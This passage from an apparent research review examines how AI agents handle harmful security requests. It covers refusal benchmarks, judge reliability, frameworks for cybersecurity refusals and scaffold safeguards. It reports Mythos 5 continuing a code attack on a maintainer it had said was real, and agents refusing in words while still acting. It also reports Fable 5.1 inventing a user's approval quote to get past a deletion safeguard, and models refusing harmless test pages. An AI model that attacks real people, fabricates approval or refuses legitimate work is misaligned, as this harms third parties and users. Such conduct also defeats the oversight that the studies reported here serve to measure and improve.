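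Neither figure estimates how often an agent in ordinary use would do this. Anthropic's total covers every run in which Anthropic thought Claude might have reached the internet, and probably includes many in which Claude had no reason or no opportunity to attack anyone. The review also missed some runs, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident among them. AISI's figure comes from a single exercise with unusually permissive settings. The runs in that exercise were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online.

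### Replaying the attack

AISI then tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer because it believed the maintainer was fictional. During the exercise, the model had called its targets "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the scaffold's summary of the long session and cut it off just before the model submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the model was on the real internet.

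The researchers had the model resume its task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, with simulated replies to its tool calls so that it could not affect anyone. In separate runs from the same summaries, they asked it directly about the maintainer and about what the exercise allowed.

With about four additions, most of Mythos 5's answers described the attack as harmful and outside the exercise. But its attack rate did not fall, and it continued the attack in every run even with all 16 additions. Since the additions corrected the model's false beliefs about the maintainer, those beliefs cannot fully explain why it attacked.

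A direct order worked much better. When the researchers also added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but it is clearly far below 100%. The model could usually follow a prohibition, but without one it failed to conclude from the facts that it should not attack, even though it could reach that conclusion when asked.

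Other models showed the same gap as Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues report that six of the seven models they compared frequently attacked in circumstances where they said that doing so would harm real people: Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but not in the rest.

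The models' written reasoning offers a partial explanation. Models explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also gave clearly invalid reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files.

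Of the incidents, this one comes closest to a comparison between chat and an agent, because the model had the same information when it answered and when it acted. It resembles the finding by Gupta and colleagues that models take forbidden actions on requests they refuse in chat. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they could not test this because they lacked details of the training.

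But answering a question about harm is easier than refusing a harmful request, because the question directs the model's attention to the harm. A user who wants an attack has no reason to mention it. A closer comparison would give the model the same edited summary in a chat window and ask it to write the next step of the attack. If the model refused there but attacked as an agent, the setting would be the likely cause. If it wrote the step in both settings, the direct question would have made it look more cautious than it was.

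The replay also began late, after the model had spent a long time preparing the attack. It therefore shows how hard the models were to stop, but is weaker evidence of how readily they would start an attack.

Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models that did not attack in any of the runs the researchers analysed. They think part of the improvement may come from its greater awareness that its alignment might be being tested, since models that suspect such a test generally do not attack. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognized the simulation too often for its results to mean much.

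## How far can the measurements be trusted?

A refusal rate depends not only on the model but also on the requests researchers choose, the software that delivers them and the judge that labels the replies. Using the rate to measure safety also assumes that a refusal means nothing harmful happened and that accepting a request means something harmful did. The percentage can look normal even when the requests, software or judge are flawed or either assumption is false.

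### Thirteen sets of requests

For their May 2026 review, Young and Moody looked for published sets of requests that test whether a model will refuse to write malicious code. They searched five academic search engines and databases, screened the results independently, and followed up about 190 references in the papers they found. Of these references, 24 led back to sets already on their list, which suggests that they had found most of the published sets. They had missed at least one, which they added as the thirteenth set after its lead author emailed them.

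The test sets range from 100 to 12,662 items, but these counts are hard to compare. The smallest, JailbreakBench, covers misuse in general, and only about ten of its 100 items concern malware or hacking. The largest, CySecBench, consists of requests written by language models. Other sets contain test cases or half-finished programs rather than requests.

The benchmarks also categorize requests differently. CySecBench sorts them by ten types of attack, MOCHA by 13 kinds of malware and MalwareBench by 29 functions of the code, while AdvBench has no formal categories. Young and Moody had to build their own list of 22 categories to compare the benchmarks' coverage. An 80% refusal rate on one benchmark is therefore not equivalent to an 80% refusal rate on another.

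An average refusal rate can mislead even within one set of requests. The eleven models tested on RMCBench had a published average of 29%, but they refused 40% of the requests written in ordinary language and only 12% of those that supplied code to work on. Only two of the thirteen sets, RedCode and JAWS-Bench, give their requests to an agent, so most published refusal rates for malicious code were measured on models without tools.

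None of the thirteen sets reports Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement between judges, for its refusal labels. Young and Moody add that the sets lack human labels for checking automated judges. That is slightly too strong, because the MalwareBench team reports comparing three automated judges with expert labels on 300 replies. The best judge matched the experts about 80% of the time and the worst about 67%.

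### Fleiss' kappa

Judges who label almost everything "refused" will often agree by luck. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the share of pairs of judges who agree, averaged over all replies, and *P*ₑ is the share expected to agree by chance, given how often the judges use each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

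Suppose three judges label the same ten replies:

| Number of replies | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | refused | refused | refused | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | refused | refused | complied | 1 of 3 |
| 1 | refused | complied | complied | 1 of 3 |
| 1 | complied | complied | complied | 3 of 3 |

The judges agree on seven replies and split two to one on the other three, so *P* = (7 × 1 + 3 × ⅓) / 10 = 0.80. Of the 30 labels, 23 are "refused" and 7 are "complied", so *P*ₑ = (23/30)² + (7/30)² = 0.64. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or about 0.44.

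Even with 80% agreement, the refusal rate for these ten replies is 90% according to judge A, 80% according to judge B and 60% according to judge C. That 30-point spread is larger than many of the differences researchers have reported between chat and agents.

Kappa also depends on the mix of replies. If the judges had still split on three replies but used the two labels equally often, *P* would again be 0.80, but *P*ₑ would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.60. A low kappa for a model that refuses nearly everything may therefore reflect the lack of variety in its replies more than the judges' reliability, which is a good reason to publish the raw agreement as well.

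### Automated judges

Plain refusals in chat seem fairly easy to label. Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to decide whether a model had refused, then had Claude Fable 5 label 538 of the same replies. The two agreed on 97.4% of them, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.94. But Anthropic made both judges, so they could share the same mistakes. Young and Moody recommend panels of judges from several companies for this reason.

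Judging whether a reply is harmful is much harder. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared seven automated judges and found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For attacks that split a harmful aim into several requests, kappa was below 0.10. It rose to 0.81 on a subset of "high-confidence" replies, but these were selected using the judges' agreement, so a high value was almost guaranteed.

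*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested automated judges against 6,642 human labels collected for the study. The labels covered four open-weight models' replies to harmful requests, which were sent either plainly or with one of several bypass methods. On average, the automated judges did only slightly better than chance.

That result is less damning than it sounds, because people labeled only replies that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. Straightforward refusals, which any judge should get right, were mostly absent. For attack success rates, though, the replies marked harmful are exactly the ones that researchers count. People considered just 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, evidently because two percentages changed places.)

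Cruder methods, such as searching replies for typical refusal phrases, are even less reliable. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared models with and without scaffolds and used a language model to judge refusals. Using a phrase search instead would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings.

### A failed run is not a refusal

A model can also fail at a task without refusing it, and David and Gervais designed their experiment to distinguish the two. They wrote 30 small security tasks, all authorized and confined to a sandbox, with six in each of five classes: finding a flaw, checking whether an attacker could reach it, producing evidence that it could be triggered, confirming that a patch worked, and writing a report. A program checked every result against a fixed standard.

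The researchers compared four official models with altered versions, published by other people, that were meant to refuse less. If safety training was holding the official models back, the altered versions should have done better. Each model attempted every task five times, which made 1,500 runs, including those with two extra prompts for the largest model. The models also attempted 20 ordinary coding tasks, such as fixing a simple bug, for another 800 runs.

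| Runs that succeeded, official → altered version | Security (30 tasks) | Everyday coding (12 tasks) | Standard code repair (8 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% → 14.0% | 0.0% → 40.0% | 0.0% → 37.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% → 10.7% | 0.0% → 51.7% | 0.0% → 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% → 2.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.5% → 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% → 0.0% | 1.7% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

The two Gemma pairs do not establish that safety training suppresses security work, although their results on security tasks alone suggest it. The altered 31B model succeeded in 21 of 150 security runs and the official one in a single run, but the gap was even wider on ordinary coding, where there was nothing to refuse. Whatever held back the official model was therefore not specific to security. David and Gervais had set four conditions for blaming safety training, and one was that no such gap appear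 on ordinary coding. In the Qwen and Llama pairs, the altered versions did no better on security tasks, and possibly worse.

The logs of the 31B model's 600 security runs contain no refusals, so refusal cannot explain its failures. In one typical failure, the official model read the right file and wrote a plausible report but named the wrong function. Counting every unsuccessful run as a refusal would have put the 31B model's refusal rate at 99.3% instead of zero.

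Many failures came from the scaffold's rules for calling tools. In a stricter version of the scaffold, the official 31B model failed all 50 trial runs by repeatedly listing the same files or sending malformed tool calls, while the altered version had one such failure. When David and Gervais made the scaffold repair some of these errors, the tool failures disappeared, but the official model still completed none of the tasks. It also completed none of its 100 ordinary coding runs, which is surprisingly poor for a model of its size, so the scaffold probably still didn't suit it.

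Altering a model to refuse less can also damage it. In the security runs, the altered Llama failed because of tool errors 124 times out of 150, compared with 35 for the official version. Comparing the two therefore doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, whichever model does better.

#### When the prompt stated that the work was authorized

David and Gervais also ran the official Gemma 4 31B with a statement that its task was local, authorized, defensive and sandboxed. The model succeeded in none of 150 runs with the statement and in one run without it. Three other wordings, tried on ten of the tasks, also produced no successes. A separate prompt meant to reduce refusals made no difference either.

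The model had not been refusing, so this result cannot show whether telling a model about its authorization reduces refusals. Testing that would need a model that refuses some authorized tasks it is capable of completing.

#### How certain the results are

Each model attempted the same 30 tasks five times, so, as in Anthropic's Claude Code test, repeated runs of the same task may not be independent. If all 150 pairs of runs were independent, a gap as large as the one between the two Gemma 31B versions would arise by chance about once in 90,000 experiments. When David and Gervais grouped the runs by task, this rose to about once in 42. The gap is still probably real, but the evidence is far weaker than the first calculation implies.

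Two automated reviewers also labeled 120 of the Gemma runs without knowing which version had produced them. They agreed well with each other on whether a run had succeeded (kappa 0.87) and less well on the main reason for failure (0.62). Both agreed poorly with the original labels on that reason (0.25 and 0.37). They agreed perfectly about refusals, but Gemma's security runs contained no refusals. A test that treats some failures as hidden refusals depends on judging why an agent failed, which is evidently harder than judging whether it failed.

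### Words, actions and working results

An agent can refuse in words and still act. Cartagena and Teixeira count such runs separately, but AgentHarm does not. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes the same pattern in open-weight models that received plain harmful requests and could choose whether to search for material. The models started the search and then declined in writing. Ge, Sun and colleagues reported in *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (July 2026) that coding agents go on to execute more than their refusal rates suggest.

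Checking actions directly avoids this problem but requires defining which actions are forbidden. Gupta and colleagues wrote 20 rules that inspect each tool call, for example to see whether a required approval is missing. The rules cannot catch types of harm they don't cover, and they also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of the runs with harmless requests. This error is small compared with the rates they found for most models, but it matters more for Command R 7B, which rarely used its tools.

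Counting the requests that agents accept can overstate harm. In JAWS-Bench, agents accepted far more requests than led to working malware. The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also measure willingness, because reviewers could mark malicious code as harmful even if it would not run. Willingness is a reasonable measure of whether safety training worked, but a poor measure of likely damage, since an attacker gains little from a broken program. However, an agent that can test and repair its own code may soon get it working.

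### Comparisons that change more than the setting

Chat and agent requests are rarely identical. Like the tool-framing pairs, Gupta and colleagues' requests differ in wording as well as in the presence of tools, because the agent versions name specific tools and the chat versions mention none. Their main measure also covers only requests that a model had refused in chat. A model that answers inconsistently would accept some of these on a second attempt in chat, so repeating the chat run would show how much of the failure rate comes from the tools.

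Scaffolds also affect how well a model performs tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five commercial models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general tasks for AI assistants. The choice of scaffold alone changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. If the same is true of harmful tasks, a better scaffold could greatly raise an attack success rate without making the model any less likely to refuse.

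Sometimes the scaffold changes the test question. Gringras gave six models the same test items directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. Two scaffolds lowered the combined safety score by only 0.8 points, but the third lowered it by 7.3. That scaffold split each question into smaller ones and usually left out the multiple-choice options. When Gringras restored the options on 200 of the questions, four of five models regained between 40% and 91% of the score they had lost. Much of the apparent drop in safety therefore came from the missing options.

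The two small effects are not evidence that agents refuse as often as chatbots. Most of the items concern social bias, flattery or common misconceptions, and only 125 of the 2,617 are requests that a model should refuse. The one scaffold with tools offered a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, and the models used them in only about a quarter of the runs with that scaffold.

Another difference is that nobody answers the agent's questions in fully automated runs. GPT-4.1 often asked for clarification in JAWS-Bench, which made it look safer than it was. On permitted tasks, the same behavior would make a careful model look useless. A good security tester would ask who owns a server before scanning it, so a test should record such a question as a separate outcome and answer it.

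### Moving targets

Models increasingly recognize tests, which can distort results in either direction. A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave better than usual, so a low rate of harmful actions may not hold outside the test. A model that mistakes real systems for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did, may carry on attacking, so a high rate could include harm the model thought was simulated. Asking the model afterwards whether it noticed the test helps only if its answer is reliable.

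Commercial products also change during and between experiments. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers because a provider had served Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used no commercial models, partly because companies update or withdraw them without notice and partly because sending harmful requests often led to account suspensions. Testing only open-weight models makes an experiment repeatable but leaves out the products most people use.

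### A test that would isolate the scaffold

A clean test would send the same request to the same version of a model, with the same safeguards, and change one component at a time. It could start with the request alone in chat, then add the scaffold's system prompt, the tool descriptions, the workspace files and finally the ability to run tools and read the results. Rodríguez and colleagues did something close to the early steps with small models. One component may matter only when another is present, so the strongest test would try every combination of the four, which requires 16 conditions instead of five.

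The wording inside each component also needs to be tested separately. Gringras's main experiment could not separate the effects of the scaffolds' structure from those of their internal prompts, but a follow-up kept the number of model calls fixed and varied only the instructions. Telling the models to check aggressively for bias lowered their accuracy on a set of bias questions by 2 to 22 points, depending on the model. Researchers may therefore attribute an effect to the agent as a whole when it comes from one paragraph in its prompt.

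To keep the safeguards constant, researchers should leave the classifiers either on or off in every condition and record which layer stopped each request. They should score written refusals, questions to the user, attempted actions and working results separately. People should check a sample of the replies that automated judges mark as safe as well as those marked harmful, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not do.

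The test would also need more requests than most existing tests have. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 95% to 90%, researchers would need about 430 different requests in each setting if the two settings used separate sets. If both settings used the same requests, about 150 could be enough in the best case, where no request is refused only in the setting with fewer refusals. Anthropic's Claude Code test has 61 requests.

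Each harmful request should have a permitted counterpart that requires similar technical work, such as scanning a server that the user can prove they own. Every condition should also include ordinary coding tasks, which would reveal a scaffold that simply prevents the model from working, as David and Gervais's controls did. Only the developer or a tester with special access, such as AISI, could run the whole design on a commercial model, because other researchers cannot keep the model's version constant or switch off its classifiers.

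## On what should the decision about a security request rest?

Any count of refusals depends on a decision about which requests a model should refuse. In security, people disagree about that decision and about which facts should settle it. A developer could base it on the request's topic, the user's stated purpose, the technical work involved, the files and systems around the agent, the user's identity, or the user's earlier requests. An attacker can get around each of these to some extent, and using any of them would block some honest users.

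| Ground for the decision | How an attacker can get around it | Who loses out by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Topic, such as hacking | Describe the work without the usual words | Students and defenders who use those words openly |
| Stated intent | Lie, or give no purpose | A trainer who writes an attacker's part for an exercise |
| Technical content | Split the work into harmless-looking pieces | A hired tester, whose job is to do what attackers do |
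| Workspace and target | Copy files, forge a contract or disguise the target | A developer whose new project has little history |
| Verified identity | Steal an account or set up a front company | An independent researcher without the required proof |
| Pattern of requests over time | Spread the requests over several accounts or services | A bug hunter who tests many companies in a week |

Some kinds of evidence are much harder for an attacker to fake than others. An attacker can lie about intent in one sentence, but stealing a verified account is a separate crime that may fail. The technical content of a request is also fairly hard to fake, because an attacker who needs a particular piece of work eventually has to ask for it.

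### Irregular's framework

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) sets out Irregular's case for judging requests by their technical content. It is also the source of Irregular's paired prompts, which both ask the model to collect files that probably contain passwords from a company's cloud storage and then delete the activity logs. Three leading models refused the version that opened with a malicious purpose and accepted the one that didn't.

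Refusing a user who announces a crime is reasonable, but accepting the other version was a mistake, since taking passwords and deleting the logs is suspicious whatever the user says about it.

The framework rates each request on five parameters, on the assumption that the model complies fully and correctly.

| Parameter | What it measures | Scale in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Four categories, from almost none to near-full automation |
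| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user meant harm | Five categories, from negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the response would show | Four categories, from non-expert to expert |
| Defensive benefit | How much the response could improve the user's security | Four categories, from negligible to essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users would make such a request | Five categories, from extremely rare to extremely common |

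In its shorter summary, Irregular reduces every scale to low, moderate or high. Its experts rated the password request as a meaningful contribution to an attack, with moderate risk and low to moderate complexity. They thought the request had limited defensive benefit and that honest users would rarely make it.

Contribution and complexity together indicate how much the model's help would raise an attacker's chance of success. Help with a simple task adds little, because the attacker could probably do it anyway. Risk indicates how much harm a successful attack would cause. Benefit and frequency indicate how much honest defenders would gain in total. Complexity also affects this gain, since expert help is most useful to defenders who have no expert on staff.

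The ratings can distinguish between requests that a list of attack techniques would group together. Linder and colleagues compare two requests to make a program start automatically, one on Windows and one on a type of network device. MITRE's catalogue puts both under the same technique. The experts rated the Windows request low risk and quite common among honest users. They rated the network-device request medium risk and quite uncommon among those users.

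### A strict rule and a looser one

The framework doesn't determine which requests to accept, so Linder and colleagues give three example rules. The strictest allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. The other two are looser and use all five parameters.

In one ordinary defensive task, a user asks the model to review a company's DNS settings, which direct traffic to its websites and mail servers, and to propose more secure ones. In another, a user asks it to search network logs for signs of an intruder.

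| | Improving DNS settings | Searching logs for an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | Almost none | Almost none |
| Offensive risk | Medium | Low |
| Technical complexity | Practitioner | Practitioner |
| Defensive benefit | Significant | Significant |
| Expected frequency | Quite uncommon | Quite common |
| Strict rule | Refuse | Accept |
| Both looser rules | Accept | Accept |

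Linder and colleagues give all five ratings for the DNS task, but only the defensive benefit for a log search like this one. The other four ratings for the log search are assumptions, chosen to match a combination that all three rules accept.

The strict rule blocks the DNS task because of its medium risk, even though the model would contribute almost nothing to an attack. A rule that ignores how much the model contributes will often wrongly block requests like this, since much defensive work involves systems that would be dangerous if misused. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that the strict rule would block many useful defensive requests.

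A rule can also be too permissive. Under the loosest of the three, a model would accept a request to stop a monitoring system from raising alerts about certain traffic outside working hours. An administrator might want this for a large nightly backup, but it would also help a thief move data out unnoticed. Under the middle rule, the model would refuse this request and still accept the DNS task, so on these examples that rule works better than either extreme.

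Even simple rules are easy to misapply. In one of the paper's worked examples, a request with low risk and moderate benefit is refused under the strict rule, even though the rule as written allows it.

### Limits of the ratings

The ratings depend on expert judgement, and experts disagree. Linder and colleagues' annotators differed, for example, on whether extracting data from a Windows password database takes one to three years of experience or more. Expected frequency is especially subjective, because experts tend to judge it from the places where they have worked. Linder and colleagues recommend collecting labels from several experts and estimating frequency from real usage data.

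A product would also need software to assign the ratings automatically, which Linder and colleagues have not built. They illustrate their rules with examples but do not measure how many attackers a rule would stop or how many defenders it would block. The framework therefore helps people state a policy explicitly and argue about it, but there is no evidence yet that it makes a model safer.

It also rates requests one at a time. An attacker can divide an operation into steps that each contribute little, as the GTG-1002 operators did. Lowering the threshold for small steps would catch more of these operations, but it would also catch routine administration, which consists largely of the same steps. Linder and colleagues conclude that developers need other controls that assess requests together.

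The framework can also give the same ratings to a request for a script and a request to run it. Its ratings can therefore leave out the main practical difference between a chatbot and a terminal agent, which is that the agent can run code. Linder and colleagues suggest later adding a distinction between advice and execution, since some organizations may want to permit only advice.

### Looking at the target before deciding

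*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, ICML 2026) instead proposes that an agent should examine the target to work out what kind of system it is, then weigh that evidence together with the user's stated purpose. Despite the similar title, this paper is separate work, from Gray Swan and Carnegie Mellon University.

The paper sorts targets into three groups:

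- **Red:** the agent always refuses to attack government, healthcare, power grid and transportation systems.
- **Green:** the agent always helps with obvious practice targets, such as capture-the-flag servers.
- **Yellow:** for everything else, the decision depends on context.

Most security work falls into the yellow category, so the framework does not settle the hardest decisions. Jones and colleagues present it as a starting point for discussion with policymakers and the security profession.

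The researchers tested eight models in OpenAI's Codex scaffold on 20 website-security tasks, with five runs of each. In one version, the agent saw a harmless dummy page at a real organization's web address, so refusing was a mistake. In another, it saw the real website of an organization in a red category, with a vulnerable page inserted by the researchers, so refusing was correct.

| Share of runs refused | Harmless dummy page | Real website |
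|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 100% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less |

Several models did almost the opposite of what the framework requires. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every run against the dummy page and none against the real websites. The target probably does not explain this reversal, because the wording of the requests also mattered. When asked why they had gone ahead against the real websites, the models often cited authorization and limits on the scope of the work, neither of which they could verify.

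Looking at the target did not help much either. After an agent's first look at the real website, Jones and colleagues asked it whether the site was a live system or a test. Depending on the model, agents answered correctly in 25% to 98% of cases, yet most models carried on with the task. When the address was misleading, no model was correct more than 15% of the time. Agents recognized a live system and then refused, as the researchers wanted, in only 18 of the 800 runs against the real websites.

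Better evidence about the target is useful only if the model acts on it. The models in this test date from late 2025 and early 2026, and some current ones may do better. But Mythos 5 showed a similar gap in AISI's replay, where it attacked a maintainer despite ample evidence that the person was real.

The red category also has a drawback, because an agent that always refuses would turn away the testers hired by hospitals and power companies, which need security testing more than most organizations do. Anthropic's most permissive access tier instead allows approved teams to run authorized tests on systems such as power grids, so checking who the testers are becomes much more important.

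### The rules developers apply now

Anthropic's safeguard classifiers for Claude Fable 5 sort security requests into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, tampering with logs, removing stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving between machines in a network | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
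| Low-risk dual use | Listing public services, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow in many cases, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, studying how malware works | Allow, apart from errors |

Like Irregular, Anthropic compares what attackers and defenders would gain. It prohibits activities that would help attackers far more than defenders, although it acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of them, such as techniques for avoiding detection. Irregular's password request would probably be in the prohibited tier with or without the malicious opening, because it includes deleting logs. The DNS task would probably count as benign network administration.

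The high-risk tier is harder to justify on content alone. Anthropic says that the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. A classifier that reads only the conversation cannot verify identity or authorization, so for ordinary Fable 5 users it is meant to block legitimate and harmful requests alike.

#### Source code and compiled programs

In September 2026, Anthropic relaxed one of these restrictions for Fable 5.1. It now lets any user search for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form in which programmers write software. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which have been converted from source code into a form that computers can run but people find very hard to read. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code for their own software, whereas attackers often lack it.

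Whether a file is source code or compiled software is much easier to recognize than the user's purpose, but it is only a rough guide to who is asking. Anyone can download the source code of an open-source project, including an attacker looking for a flaw in it. A hospital that buys a medical device may receive only the compiled software, so its security staff could not use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in it. Malware usually arrives in compiled form too, and Anthropic treats studying it as benign, so the classifier must distinguish malware analysis from searching compiled software for flaws.

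OpenAI also seems to treat compiled programs as sensitive. According to *Principles for Balancing AI Cyber Capabilities and Risks*, an unsigned online summary, OpenAI let vetted users analyze such programs through a special model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

For Fable 5, Anthropic had instead aimed to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. This is sensible in principle, because refusing help that an attacker can get elsewhere achieves little. However, the limit changes whenever a competitor releases a better model, so users cannot easily predict which requests Fable will accept.

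#### Anthropic's usage policy

The written rules for users are based on authorization. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits finding or exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's permission. It does not prohibit lawful security research and testing on systems that users own or operate, with the owner's consent, or within an authorized bug bounty program, in which a company invites outsiders to report flaws.

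Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* that this version of the policy took effect on November 12, 2026, and points out that a filter cannot identify who owns a project. Users can therefore follow the policy exactly and still be blocked, since Anthropic's classifiers let through only what the company is willing to allow without knowing who the user is. Anthropic accepts this and states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

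#### OpenAI's move to judging outputs

In 2025, OpenAI announced a move from "hard refusals" to "safe-completions", a training approach that focuses on whether the model's output is safe. A model trained this way can give partial help. Asked about a flaw, for example, it could explain the cause and the repair but leave out a working attack. This suits dual-use requests, because the model does not need to guess who is asking if its answer would be safe to give anyone.

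The approach is harder to apply to an agent because its output includes actions. A model can leave details out when it explains scanning, but an agent asked to scan someone's server has to either run the scan or not. An agent can still give partial help with some tasks, such as by finding and repairing a flaw without writing an exploit to demonstrate it.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at responding safely to unsafe requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals. The improvement extends to serious cases where the danger comes from the wider context and no single request is explicitly harmful. These results cover harmful requests in general, so they do not show how much better the model is at handling security requests.

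OpenAI also considers who is asking, so two people who send the same request may get different answers. It trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse fewer higher-risk dual-use requests, but offers it only through a vetted program called Daybreak.

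### Should a stated purpose count?

The argument for ignoring stated intent is that honest and dishonest users can give the same explanation. If a reassuring explanation makes a model more willing to help, attackers will learn to supply one, and an honest user who gives none may get less help than an attacker who lies. Irregular's experts therefore ignored stated intent when they rated requests.

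The main objection is that authorization separates a penetration test from a break-in. Two requests can have identical ratings on all five parameters even though only one user has the owner's permission. A rule based only on content must treat them the same way, so it either turns away hired testers or helps intruders.

Both arguments can be right, because claiming to be authorized is not the same as being authorized. A developer can ignore the claim and check outside the conversation whether the user is authorized. Linder and colleagues similarly suggest looser rules for users who have passed stronger identity checks. The content of a request would then determine how much proof it needs. A request for a list of public services might need none, while a request for a working exploit might require a verified employer and the owner's permission.

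Stated intent is still useful when it counts against the user. Anthropic's verification program bars any request with stated malicious intent, even in its most permissive tier. It is reasonable to give a stated bad intention more weight than a stated good one, because people rarely have a reason to invent a criminal motive and have an obvious reason to hide a real one. The rule will sometimes block a tester who is playing an attacker, but that tester can explain the exercise to the provider.

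Models do not reliably distinguish a claim from a fact. In Anthropic's audit, which ran about 4,100 sessions with each model, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization more readily than Opus 5. Another model tried to draw out bad behaviour, and a judge model scored how far the tested model treated such a claim as verified and then did something it would otherwise have declined. Mythos 5 did this about as much as Mythos 5.1.

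The audit covered many subjects besides security, and Anthropic considers its scores useful mainly for comparing models, so the result does not show how often a false claim would succeed in a terminal. Opus 5 was also a demanding comparison, because it was Anthropic's most aligned model on this audit when it was released.

When Jones and colleagues questioned Claude Opus 4.5 about tasks it had already carried out, it asked for proof of authorization, which a dishonest user could easily forge.

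An agent can invent permission. Anthropic describes a case from its own internal use in which a safeguard required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 made up a quotation from the user approving it. Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers in this and other ways in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. Even at that rate, a safeguard that depends on approval should get it directly from the person who gives it rather than through the agent.

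## Which safeguards work inside an agent?

Of the safeguards tested inside agents, classifiers that run separately from the model have the strongest published results. Instructions in the scaffold can cut misuse sharply, but their effect varies so much between models that developers have to test them on each model. Sandboxes and account monitoring deal with problems that classifiers and instructions can't solve, but there is much less evidence on how much misuse they prevent.

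### Instructions in the scaffold

The easiest safeguard to add is an extra paragraph in the system prompt. In JAWS-Bench, Saha and colleagues used one to instruct the agent to examine the request and then the workspace before starting work, and to refuse if completing the task could cause harm. They tested the safeguard on the malicious multi-file projects, with one model from each of five families.

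Compliance fell by roughly 19 to 43 percentage points in four models but barely changed in Qwen3-235B, which had complied with 89% of the requests. Mistral Large had the largest drop but still complied with about 32% of the requests, down from 75%. GPT-4.1 started at 97% and dropped by less, so it must still have complied with more than half.

The experiment included no legitimate projects, so it did not measure how often the instruction would make an agent refuse legitimate work. Such refusals could be common, because the agent had to refuse anything that "could be a security risk", which describes most penetration testing.

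In Anthropic's chat tests, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt gave a harmful response to 5.3% of single harmful requests across 16 policy areas. On Anthropic's chat site, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, the rate was 0.5%. Refusals of permitted requests rose only from 0% to 0.3%. Current models can evidently follow safety instructions without becoming much less useful, at least in short conversations.

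Specific instructions may work better than general ones. In AISI's replay, a direct order not to attack restrained Mythos 5 far better than facts about the victim did. The more general reminder that Gupta and colleagues tested was much less effective in Qwen3-14B than in Gemma 3 27B. A Qwen3 model also responded worst in JAWS-Bench, but two cases are too few to attribute this to the model family.

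A scaffold can also repeat an instruction when the model reads new material, as Anthropic's file-reading reminder does in Claude Code. In the spring 2026 test, Sonnet 4.6 with the reminder still refused far fewer malicious requests than Mythos Preview did without it, so the reminder did not make up for using a less cautious model.

All of these instructions depend on who controls the scaffold. A company can lock the system prompt in its own product, but customers who pay for direct access to a model can write their own.

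### Training and learned prefixes

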